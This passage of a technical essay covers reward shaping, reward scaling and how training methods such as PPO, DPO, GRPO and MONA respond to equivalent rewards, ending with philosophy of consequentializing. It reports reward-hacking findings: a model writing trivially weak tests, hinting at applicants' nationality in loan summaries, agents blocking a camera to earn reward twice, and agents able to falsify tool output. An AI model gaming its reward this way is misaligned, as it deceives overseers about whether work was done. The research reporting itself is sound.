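Since Φ(s') is the same for every a', it comes out of the maximum as γΦ(s'), so the two errors are equal and both entries change by the same amount. By induction, the two tables always differ by Φ(s), which doesn't affect the choice of action. For example, an assistant with the original scores and starting estimates of 10 lowers its estimate for evasion to 9.7 after trying it once. This is 0.3 below its estimates for the other answers, as before.

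The result needs four conditions:

- The estimates are in a table, so updating one entry leaves the others alone.
- Both learners have the same experiences and learning rate.
- The potential doesn't change during training.
- The choice of action depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state.

Most common rules for choosing actions meet the last condition, including always taking the action with the highest estimate, taking it except for an occasional random action (ε-greedy), and choosing actions by applying the Boltzmann formula to the estimates. Wiewiora extends the result to other methods that update estimates from later estimates, and concludes that anyone storing estimates in a table might as well set their starting values instead of changing the reward.

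The equivalence also explains how shaping can slow learning. In tasks with a goal to reach, if the starting estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, high starting estimates keep the growth polynomial, because trying an action lowers its estimate and leads the agent to choose an untried one.

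### Shifting the potential by a constant

Adding a constant to the potential doesn't change which policies are best if the process never ends, but it shifts every starting estimate. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) worked out when this helps. If all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises an estimate only when the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. Shaped rewards should exceed this threshold for good moves but not for bad ones. For the assistant, the threshold is 0, so the first update raises the estimate for evasion if it scores 0.4 but not if it scores −0.6.

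Their remedy is to shift the potential so that it adds

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

to each reward, where r is the usual reward for a step. A move then clears the bar exactly when the original shaping term is positive.

One test in a grid used a potential based on the exact distance to the goal, shifted by different constants. When only the goal gave a reward, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched its initial value estimates. When each step gave a reward of -1, again only one shift helped, and only in some runs. Terminal states must keep a potential of zero, so a large shift changes the reward for ending the episode. In this test, it made any ending attractive, including running out of time, and some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had been cut off.

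The shift also mattered for neural networks. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill and the agent loses 1 per step, the agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1. The shift of 1, which cancels the penalty for each step, worked best. In Cart Pole, where the agent gains 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, shifts of zero or below led to faster learning than no shaping, but the agent had almost no success with positive shifts.

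Adding a constant to every reward can also affect training, even without any other shaping. *Reward Centering* (2024) found that it makes standard discounted methods do much worse on endless tasks, and that subtracting a running average of the rewards removes the problem. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every value, and the learner has to fit that 100 along with the small differences that affect its choices. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) tested centering on simulated robots and measured average gains of 9% to 158%, depending on the algorithm.

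### What breaks with neural networks

A neural network computes all its estimates from shared weights, so an update for one state changes the estimates for others. The gap between Wiewiora's two learners can therefore move away from Φ(s). Müller and Kudenko also point out that a state's estimates may be far from their starting values by the time the agent first visits it.

Many programs train a policy network together with a second network, called the critic, that estimates the value of each state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used method of this kind that limits how far each update can move the policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show when shaping would make no difference to it. If the critic's estimate under the shaped reward is V(s) − Φ(s), its prediction error is

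r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s') − V(s)

which is the error without shaping. The policy would get the same signal from either reward. But a new critic has to learn to subtract Φ, and several common features of training interfere.

Normalisation is one reason equivalent rewards can train differently. Many programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread. Shaping changes the spread, so it also changes the size of the task's own reward after normalisation.

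Time limits also cause trouble. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes it as a common mistake to treat a timeout as a real ending. An assistant that is always honest should expect 10 from any step onwards. If the program cuts the episode off and assumes nothing follows, the target for the last honest answer is 1 instead of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Bootstrapping fixes this by adding the critic's estimate of what would have come next. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this raised the total reward of simulated walking robots by about 10–20%. A learner that bootstraps doesn't treat the last state as terminal, so that state should keep its usual potential instead of zero.

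Finally, the potential often depends on the agent's exact position, but the agent may see only what is nearby. The critic then has to estimate V − Φ without the information that determines Φ.

### Shaping in practice: 160 runs in a small grid

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured these effects with PPO on two tasks from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In both, the agent crosses a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite one, through the single opening in a barrier. The barrier is a wall in one task and lava in the other, and stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. The agent has no memory, sees either 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 squares, and has 324 steps to reach the goal. It gets a reward only at the goal, and the reward is larger if it arrives sooner.

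They compared this reward with two shaped versions, one using the straight-line distance to the goal as its potential and the other using the length of the shortest path around the barrier. They ran each combination 10 times, for 3 million steps per run, and chose the main comparisons in advance. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training.

| Barrier and view | No shaping | Straight line | Shortest path |
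|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 by 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 by 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

On the lava task, the shortest-path potential sped up learning with both views, although with the larger view its advantage over the unshaped reward was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0499). The unshaped agents' main problem was finding the opening, and the shortest path leads through it. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit on the lava task, and it slowed learning on the wall task with the small view (p = 0.002).

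Shaping also more than doubled early deaths. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes ended in lava, against 23% without shaping. With the smaller view, the figures were 58% and 19%. The cause is the rule that terminal states have a potential of zero. The potential was −1 at the start and rose towards 0 at the goal, so an agent halfway there gained 0.5 by stepping into lava, but at most 0.12 by stepping forward. Over a whole episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training hasn't learned this.

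A comparison bonus, which was not potential shaping, rewarded each rise in the straight-line potential but did not penalize falls. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned either task. An agent could collect about 2 in discounted bonuses by moving back and forth between two squares, which is comparable to the return for reaching the goal.

On the wall task with the small view, 3 of the 10 shortest-path runs never learned and looped until time ran out, a failure that remains unexplained. The shaping term gives a small positive reward for standing still far from the goal, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential up by 1 to turn that reward into a penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still failed. They suggest that the critic may be unable to learn V − Φ from a small view, or that normalisation is the cause, but they tested neither explanation. These results come from two small tasks and one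 configuration of PPO, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to other settings.

### Potentials that change during training

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential instead of designing one. They ask a model that handles both images and text which of two images from the task is closer to the goal, then train a network on the answers. They retrain the network as the agent reaches new places. Because the network only supplies a potential, its mistakes should slow learning rather than change the goal. Reaching the goal earns 1, and they keep the potential below 0.9 so that the final step still brings a positive reward when the potential drops to zero.

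Müller and Kudenko's agent stores past moves and learns from them repeatedly, so they recompute the stored shaping rewards after each retraining. Bahrpeyma warns that this can be done incorrectly. Suppose a stored move went from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 3. With γ = 0.9, its shaping reward was 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. Retraining then changes the potentials to 4 and 6. Updating both gives 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4, which is ordinary shaping with the new potentials. Updating only the destination gives 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, and the potentials no longer cancel. Müller and Kudenko's formula uses only the current potential function, which suggests that they update both, but Bahrpeyma considers their description inconclusive.

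Even when shaping rewards are stored and updated correctly, the critic has to keep relearning its value estimates as the potential changes. When a state's potential rises from 2 to 4, the correct value estimate for that state falls by 2, although the task hasn't changed. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which way of storing and updating these rewards works best.

### Choosing among equivalent rewards

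If equivalent rewards train differently, a designer can look for the one that trains best. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that must cope with errors in the reward. A common approach is to train the agent against an adversary that picks the worst reward within some distance of the designer's. Some of the adversary's possible changes are pure shaping, which can't hurt the agent. Noise in the adversary's estimates moves its search among these harmless changes, which wastes effort. Liu and colleagues therefore replace each reward with its smallest equivalent, with size measured in the same way as the adversary's distance limit.

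One experiment tested how much the choice between equivalent rewards matters by training a simulated two-legged robot with disturbed rewards. The average return was −260 with the original reward and −188 with the smallest equivalent reward. Adding back a quarter, a half and three quarters of the removed shaping term lowered the return to −197, −207 and −252. In theory, all five versions define the same objective up to a constant, so the difference comes from training. A random shaping term gave −226, but runs varied so much that this may be no improvement on the original.

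### Multiplying every reward by a constant

Like shaping, multiplying every reward by a positive constant has an effect that depends on the learner. If the learner stores its estimates in a table and starts them at zero, every estimate is multiplied by the same constant, so the action with the highest estimate stays the same.

However, exploration can change. Multiplying the scores by ten makes an assistant that follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 honest 99.7% of the time instead of 52%, so it rarely tries anything else. Larger rewards also reduce exploration when the learner gets a bonus for acting randomly, because they outweigh the bonus.

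Larger rewards can also cause larger training steps, because stochastic gradient descent, the simplest way to train a network, adjusts the weights in proportion to the error. Adam, a popular alternative, divides each step by the typical size of recent ones, which cancels much of this effect. But if the policy and the critic share weights, the scale of the reward may still affect how much each of them changes those weights. Many programs also clip updates, shrinking any above a certain size. If large errors in the critic trigger the clipping, the policy learns more slowly too.

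Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *After Cooperation Is Learned*, show how large the effect can be. They took two agents that had already learned to cooperate in a game of producing and exchanging goods, multiplied the rewards by a constant, and continued training with Adam. The table shows how many of 60 runs lost cooperation, by the original measure, in three versions of the program.

| Rewards multiplied by | Critic shares layers with the policy | Critic can't change the shared layers | No critic |
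|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 |

The reward scale had little effect unless training the critic also changed the layers that the policy used. The result also depended on the optimizer and the game. With stochastic gradient descent, no run of the same game lost cooperation. In a second game, about keeping a river clean, every run with Adam lost cooperation, at every scale and even without a critic.

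There may be no single best reward scale. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained a network to tune another algorithm and divided its rewards by the problem size. This raised the rate at which the network found good policies from 0.05 to 0.29 for problems of size 100, but results became poor on larger problems.

Some programs avoid large rewards by clipping each one to lie between −1 and 1, which can change the objective. For example, multiplying the assistant's scores by 10 gives 10, 4 and 0. Clipping turns these into 1, 1 and 0, so evasion now earns the same reward as honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that clipping teaches an agent to seek frequent positive events, whatever their size, and describes PopArt, a method that handles very different reward scales without clipping.

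### Learning from rewards A, B and C

Reward A scores the assistant's answer, and reward B scores the record of that answer on arrival in the state that contains it. Both give the same number after every possible move, so a program that learns only from its own experience trains identically on either one, given the same augmented states and random numbers.

Under reward C, which pays for the record one step later, an assistant in state x first collects the score of its current record, ρ(x), and then the same scores as under A. For any policy, therefore,

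Q_C(x,a) = ρ(x) + γQ_A(x,a)

The term ρ(x) doesn't affect which answer is best, but the learner still has to fit it. It accounts for 55% of the variance in C's optimal Q-values if we weight all 12 combinations of record and answer equally.

*Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) trains a critic only on differences in value between states, so the critic doesn't have to learn any constant that all states share. The method performs about as well as standard PPO on 49 Atari games. It wouldn't remove ρ(x), though, because ρ(x) differs from one record to another.

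The delay in reward also affects training. Suppose the assistant learns from C with α = 0.5 and all estimates starting at 0. It answers honestly, then evasively. The honest answer earns 0 and the evasive answer earns 1, so the program raises its estimate for evading after an honest answer to 0.5. The estimate for honesty rises only when the assistant gives another honest answer, which returns it to a state that now has a higher estimated value.

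To see how much this slows learning, suppose the program updates every estimate once per round, using the estimates from the previous round. The table shows how much of the final gap between honesty and evasion the program has learned.

| Round | A or B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 69% |

Changing C's initial estimates can remove the delay. C is γ times B plus shaping with the potential −ρ, so by Wiewiora's theorem, starting C's estimates at ρ(x) instead of 0 has the same effect as training on γB from 0. With a table and an ε-greedy rule, the assistant then learns from C exactly as it would from B. For example, the first honest answer raises its estimate to 0.5 under B and to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 under C.

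The augmented state also leaves less data for each table entry, and this effect is the same for all three rewards. In the original problem, the assistant's table has 3 entries, one for each answer. With four possible records, it has 12. If the assistant gives 900 random answers, it tries each of the 3 original entries about 300 times. In the larger table, it tries each entry with a non-blank record only about 100 times, even though under A it is learning the same three numbers for each record.

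### Giving the record to a network

A network can learn that the record is irrelevant under A and apply what it learns after one record to all the others, so it doesn't need to learn each entry separately. But it could also learn to use the record. A well-trained assistant is nearly always honest, so nearly all its recent training data show an honest record. In those data, "repeat the last answer" and "be honest" lead to the same behavior. A network that had learned to repeat the last answer would keep lying after a single lie, a mistake it couldn't make if it never received the record.

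This is an inference, not a measured result. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursue things that merely coincided with reward during training, but those were objects and places, not records of the agents' own actions. Khabibullaev and Dandekar varied how much of the grid the agent could see, but didn't test whether seeing the previous action helps.

C trains a network more strongly to use the record, because the critic can't predict the next reward without it. If the critic and policy share layers, those layers will probably represent the record prominently, and the policy may start to react to it. Hao and colleagues showed that a critic can disturb a policy through shared layers, though they didn't use a reward like C. Separate networks would prevent the critic from affecting the policy this way.

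Hiding the record from the learner doesn't solve the problem under C. A Q-learner without the record would have only three estimates, and the reward that came with each answer would depend on the previous answer. If the assistant chose each answer independently of the last, all three answers would receive the same reward on average, so the learner would find no difference between honesty and lying. A method that scores each answer by the whole return that follows it could still find that honesty is best, but the previous answer's score would add noise to every estimate.

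## Rewards for language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Researchers who train such a model with reinforcement learning usually treat writing as an MDP. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define the state as the prompt plus every token so far, and the action as the next token. Each transition adds the chosen token to the text. The process stops when the model produces an end marker, and there is usually no discounting (γ = 1). *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which every token has a reward of 0 except the end marker, whose reward is the score of the whole response.

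The assistant in the earlier examples needed an augmented state to record its last answer. A text needs no such addition because it already contains every token the model has written. If the model adds token a to text s, the new text s + a shows both what was there before and what the model chose. A score for the token can therefore be read as a score for the resulting text:

R(s,a) = ρ(s + a)

Reward A scores the action, which is the token the model chooses, and reward B scores the record of that token in the resulting text. For a language model, these are the same function because the transition consists of adding the chosen token to the text, so the action is always recorded correctly.

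Reward C still leaves out the last action of an episode, so every response earns 0 under C if the only score comes with the end marker.

Researchers can also treat the whole response as a single action, and *CPGD* (2025) lists this option alongside the token-level version. *ArCHer* (2024) covers agents that write several messages and receive a reward after each one. It constructs a token-level MDP in which any policy has the same value as in the message-level MDP.

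All this holds only for what is in the text. When a coding agent writes a command to delete a file, the text records the command, but whether the file is gone depends on the computer. A reward for writing the command and a reward for the file being gone will differ if the command fails. Copying the computer's reply into the text helps only if the reply is accurate, and an agent that can edit the program producing the reply can falsify it, like the assistant that can alter its own record. The text also becomes incomplete if the software cuts or summarises the early parts of a long session.

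### Step scores and final scores

A developer can score each step of a response, such as each line of a proof (process supervision), or give one score at the end (outcome supervision). The two rewards differ only by potential shaping if the final score is the sum of the step scores, the state includes the whole history, and the discount factor γ is 1.

To see this, let S(s) be the sum of the step scores earned so far. The text determines this sum, so we can use it to define a potential: Φ(s) = −S(s) while the text is unfinished, and zero once it is finished. A step with score r then earns

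r + Φ(s') − Φ(s) = r − (S(s) + r) + S(s) = 0

if the text continues, and

r + 0 + S(s) = S(s) + r

if it ends there, which is the sum of all the step scores. Suppose the assistant gives an honest answer, an evasive one and a lie, with all three kept in the text:

| Answer | Step score | Potential before | Potential after | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Evasive | 0.4 | −1 | −1.4 | 0 |
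| Lie | 0 | −1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

The potential starts and ends at zero, so each response gets the same return under both rewards. The derivation would fail if the state held only the last answer, because S would not be a function of the state.

The equivalence also fails with discounting. At γ = 0.9, one honest answer followed by two lies returns 1 under the step scores, while two lies followed by an honest answer return 0.81. A final score of 1 is discounted to 0.81 in both cases, so only the step scores give a higher return when the honest answer comes earlier.

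Several recent methods use shaping to spread a final score over the steps. *Length Value Model* (2026) uses a network that predicts the length of a response as it is being written, and recommends keeping this network fixed while the language model trains so that the potential doesn't change. *TACO* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, estimates how good the agent's position is before and after each step and rewards the difference. It presents the shaping theorem as an argument for this method rather than a guarantee, because the estimates are imperfect and training also rescales the rewards.

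*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) adds up the shaping terms over a whole response, which leaves only a bonus for the quality of the final text. It claims that this preserves the optimal policy. But the bonus is a nonzero terminal potential that varies between responses, so if two correct responses had the same reward before shaping, the one with the larger bonus now has the higher reward.

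### Whether step scores are easier to learn from

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) challenged many researchers' assumption that final scores are much harder to learn from because they don't show which step went wrong. Their work covers learning from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Their procedure fits step scores to half of the attempts so that they add up to the observed totals, fills in step scores for the other half, and then runs any algorithm that needs step scores.

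The fitted scores could be too high for one step and too low for another, so that the errors cancel in the total. Jia and colleagues show that such errors would appear in some totals if different attempts pass through the same states. Suppose many routes lead into a state and many lead out. An error on one route in would have to cancel against the error on every route out, which is possible only if the errors on the routes out are all about the same.

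They prove that the error in estimating a policy's return is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C/n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, and C measures how well the data cover the policy's choices. (The formula leaves out a factor for the number of candidate reward functions.) Methods that see the step scores also need more data as C grows, so Jia and colleagues conclude that final scores are no harder to learn from, up to powers of H. That allowance is generous. For a fixed error, the bound on n grows with H³, so ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as much data.

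C is the largest ratio between how often the policy makes a choice in some state and how often the data contain that choice in that state. Suppose the data come from ten coin tosses, the state is only the number of the toss, and the policy always chooses heads. It chooses heads twice as often as the data do at each toss, so C is 2. If the state is instead the whole sequence of tosses, the policy always reaches ten heads, which appears in the data once in 1,024 attempts on average, so C is 1,024.

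Text is like the second case. When Jia and colleagues discuss training on preferences between responses, they acknowledge that good coverage of individual choices in this setting requires good coverage of whole responses. Because the state holds the whole history, step scores and their sum are equivalent, but the guarantee is also weak for language models.

When the learner gathers its own data, learning from final scores can take far more attempts than learning from step scores. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two kinds of feedback are nearly equivalent if a suitable set of data could cover everything the candidate policies might do. But they also construct two-step problems in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d, the number of features the reward depends on, when it would grow only with d² under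 step scores. They also show that a learner that fits a reward first and explores afterwards may never gather the data that would correct the fit, so their algorithm fits the rewards and the values together.

A developer who has only final scores can still construct step scores. Jia and colleagues prove that using any policy's advantage function as the reward changes every policy's return by the same constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Using the Q-function instead can change the ranking. Suppose a model can answer at once for a reward of 1, or write an extra step and then answer for 0.8. With Q-values as rewards, the immediate answer earns 1, but the longer route earns 0.8 twice, for a total of 1.6. With the advantages of a policy that answers at once, the immediate answer earns 0 and the longer route earns −0.2.

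Experiments that score each step often change the information in the reward as well as its timing. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained verifiers, models that check solutions to mathematics problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that verifiers trained on human judgements of every step did about 8% better than ones trained on final answers. This result doesn't show that splitting up a final score helps, because a person who checks each step can also catch bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. No sum of existing scores would reveal such errors.

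If the information is the same, an algorithm that uses only the total reward will train identically on the final score and the step scores, but one that credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards will not. In the table above, the lie gets credit for 1.4 under the final score but for 0 under the step scores. The direction of learning is the same on average, because the credit for earlier steps cancels out over many attempts, but until then it adds noise.

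### The training method decides which changes matter

Developers rarely want a language model to maximise its reward at any cost, because the reward is unreliable for text unlike anything it was tested on. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the model as it was before this training. The goal is then to maximise

E[r(x,y)] − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, KL measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution:

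π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a function f(x) of the prompt to the reward multiplies every term by exp(f(x)/β), and Z(x) by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't reveal f(x), but the optimum doesn't depend on it. Direct preference optimization uses this to train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues later extended the result to token-level shaping with any potential.

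Scaling the scores does change the optimum. If honest answers score 1, evasions 0.4 and lies 0, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives all three equally often, the optimal model gives 52% honest answers, 29% evasions and 19% lies, like the earlier Boltzmann-rational assistant. Doubling the scores changes this to 70%, 21% and 9%, exactly as halving β would.

Doubling the rewards can also change which answer is most common. Suppose the reference model is honest 10% of the time, evades 30% of the time and lies 60% of the time. The original rewards give 21%, 34% and 45%, so lying is still the most common answer. The doubled rewards give 37%, 33% and 30%, which makes honesty the most common. Doubling the rewards without doubling β therefore changes the objective, even though the two rewards rank all policies identically when there is no penalty.

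Other methods use less information from the reward. Best-of-n selection, which doesn't train the model, samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, samples a group of responses to each prompt and replaces each reward with

(r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive one leaves the result unchanged. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that in a group of two, the better response always gets 1 and the worse one −1, whatever the gap between them. They also work out where training settles, leaving aside a rule that limits the size of updates. GRPO's penalty for leaving the reference model acts differently from the usual one, so the result isn't proportional to exp(r/β). For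 groups of two, their conditions give

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − P(y)/β)

where P(y) is the chance that another response from the model is worse than y, minus the chance that it is better.

The table shows how often each method gives an honest answer, an evasive answer and a lie. All three are equally likely under the reference model, and β = 1 where there is a penalty.

| Scores | Usual penalty | Best of two | GRPO, groups of two |
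|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 52%, 29%, 19% | 56%, 33%, 11% | 58%, 24%, 18% |
| 6, 5.4, 5 (adding 5) | 52%, 29%, 19% | 56%, 33%, 11% | 58%, 24%, 18% |
| 2, 0.8, 0 (doubling) | 70%, 21%, 9% | 56%, 33%, 11% | 58%, 24%, 18% |
| 1, 0.16, 0 (squaring) | 56%, 24%, 20% | 56%, 33%, 11% | 58%, 24%, 18% |

With larger groups, GRPO is sensitive to the spacing between scores. In a group with one answer of each kind, it normalizes both the original and doubled scores to 1.30, −0.16 and −1.14, but the squared scores to 1.40, −0.52 and −0.88.

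GRPO also scales the scores for each prompt separately. If the scores for one prompt are 0.501, 0.5004 and 0.5, they become 1.30, −0.16 and −1.14 as well. A difference of 0.001 on that prompt therefore affects training as much as a difference of 1 on another. A developer who wanted the smaller difference to count for less would have to do so another way, such as by showing the model that prompt less often.

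### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Developers often judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection. But it also proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model arbitrarily slowly, while a very inaccurate one can train it quickly.

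The difference comes from the variance of the reward over the responses the language model is likely to write. If these all get nearly the same score, the model has little to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount, and this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer.

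The variance also depends on the model being trained. With scores of 1, 0.4 and 0, the variance is 0.169 for an assistant that gives each answer equally often, but only 0.011 for one that lies 98% of the time and gives each of the other two answers 1% of the time. A reward that works well for training one model can therefore work badly for another.

To test this, Razin and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five others to imitate it, using different mixtures of responses from the language model itself and from elsewhere. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which kept the order of all responses but reduced the gaps between them. They put all the rewards on a common scale, so the differences in variance don't come simply from multiplying by a constant. Some of their measurements were:

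| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the model's own responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained only on other responses | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, three times with each reward. Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. The average of variance and overall accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94, though the experiment compared only a handful of rewards.

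For the first couple of passes, training on some imitations worked better than training on the true reward itself. But the true reward then stopped rising sooner than it did with direct training, and with enough training it could fall as the model exploited the imitation's mistakes. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, training on the one with the highest variance increased that model's own reward the most, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise as much. Which reward model worked best also depended on the language model being trained.

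### Optimising one step at a time

Even when the rewards are fixed, the objective depends on over how many steps training maximises them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximises the total reward over an episode, with Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which maximises only the reward for the current step. In the second method, any planning has to come from an overseer who scores each action by how useful it looks for the future.

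One-step training amounts to setting γ = 0, so step scores and final scores are no longer equivalent, because the model learns nothing about its earlier steps from a single score at the end. Shaping can also change the objective. If the overseer's approval were a potential difference, it would cancel over the episode in ordinary training and leave the best plan unchanged. In one-step training it doesn't cancel, so it determines what the model learns.

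Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings where a plan of several steps could earn reward in an unwanted way.

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned rewards for writing correct tests, but not for testing the task thoroughly. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. With one-step training, it earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

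In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe identical finances more favourably for some nationalities, and it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. Its performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. With one-step training, the model scored roughly as well as possible without that information, and changing the nationality had no such effect.

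The last setting was a small grid where an agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could earn the reward twice. Agents learned to do this when they planned far enough ahead, but not when they were trained to look only one step ahead.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens next. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried scoring each summary by having a frozen copy of the model decide on the loan and checking the result, which again tied the summary's reward to the final outcome. The model soon learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy used the hints.

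One-step training also can't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. It may reduce performance too, since a model won't learn an excellent plan that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues presented one-step training as preparation for much more capable systems, and didn't recommend it for those of early 2025.

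*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) revisits the grid environment. In the original team's released data for neural-network agents, ordinary training led to camera-blocking 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With one-step training and ideal approval, camera-blocking fell to 0% and the intended behaviour rose to 99.9%. Heath took these figures from the released data and did not retrain the agents, so they aren't an independent replication.

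He also replaced the ideal approval with a learned one, which scored an action by how likely it was to belong to good behaviour rather than cheating. His best agent with learned approval never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may not have learned enough to cheat or to do the task properly.

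## Whether recommending the same choices makes two objectives the same

Two rewards can rank every policy the same way and still train a program differently. That alone doesn't make them different objectives, since two teachers can teach the same lesson with different success. And there is a short argument that a reward for honest answers and a reward for honest records are the same objective:

1. An objective is nothing over and above the choices it recommends.
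2. Rewriting an action score as a state score doesn't change which choices it recommends.
3. So the rewritten score is the same objective.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Moral philosophers have argued about very similar premises since at least the 1990s, because their field also uses a form of rewriting.

### Moral rules as rankings of outcomes

Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. A rule against breaking promises seems to conflict with this view, because the rule concerns the act rather than its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains how to restate such a rule. An act's outcome covers everything that would be true if the agent performed it, including the act itself. We can then rank outcomes that contain a broken promise below those that don't. Rewriting reward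 A, which scores the answer, as reward B, which scores the record of it, is similar.

The restated ranking often has to differ from person to person. Suppose Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Many people think Abe should keep his promise, although two broken promises are worse than one. The usual solution is to give Abe a ranking in which his own broken promise counts for more than theirs. Reward B does this automatically, because the record contains only the assistant's own answers.

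But neither A nor B amounts to a strict rule against lying. Suppose one lie now would save the assistant from having to lie at the next two steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, lying now and then being honest twice returns 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, while being honest now and then lying twice returns 1, so both rewards recommend the lie. Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that to restate a rule that forbids the lie, each agent would have to count her own lie now as far worse than her own future lies. An action-scored reward is therefore closer to a ranking of outcomes than to a moral rule, and going from A to B is a smaller step than the one philosophers argue about.

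### Reasons that make no difference to choices

Dreier's *In Defense of Consequentializing* defends a version of the first premise. Dreier thinks that two moral theories that give the same verdicts in every possible case differ only in notation, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Suppose one person calls equality a good feature of outcomes. Another, following John Rawls, denies this but says that equality in an outcome helps make an act right. If equality affects every choice in the same way for both of them, Dreier sees no real disagreement. He suspects that our idea of a good outcome has too little content of its own to differ from our idea of what to choose.

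The main objection is that a moral theory also explains why acts are right. Schroeder quotes Douglas Portmore, who imagines a utilitarian, a Kantian and a contractualist agreeing that the right acts are those that maximise utility. They would still disagree about what makes those acts right.

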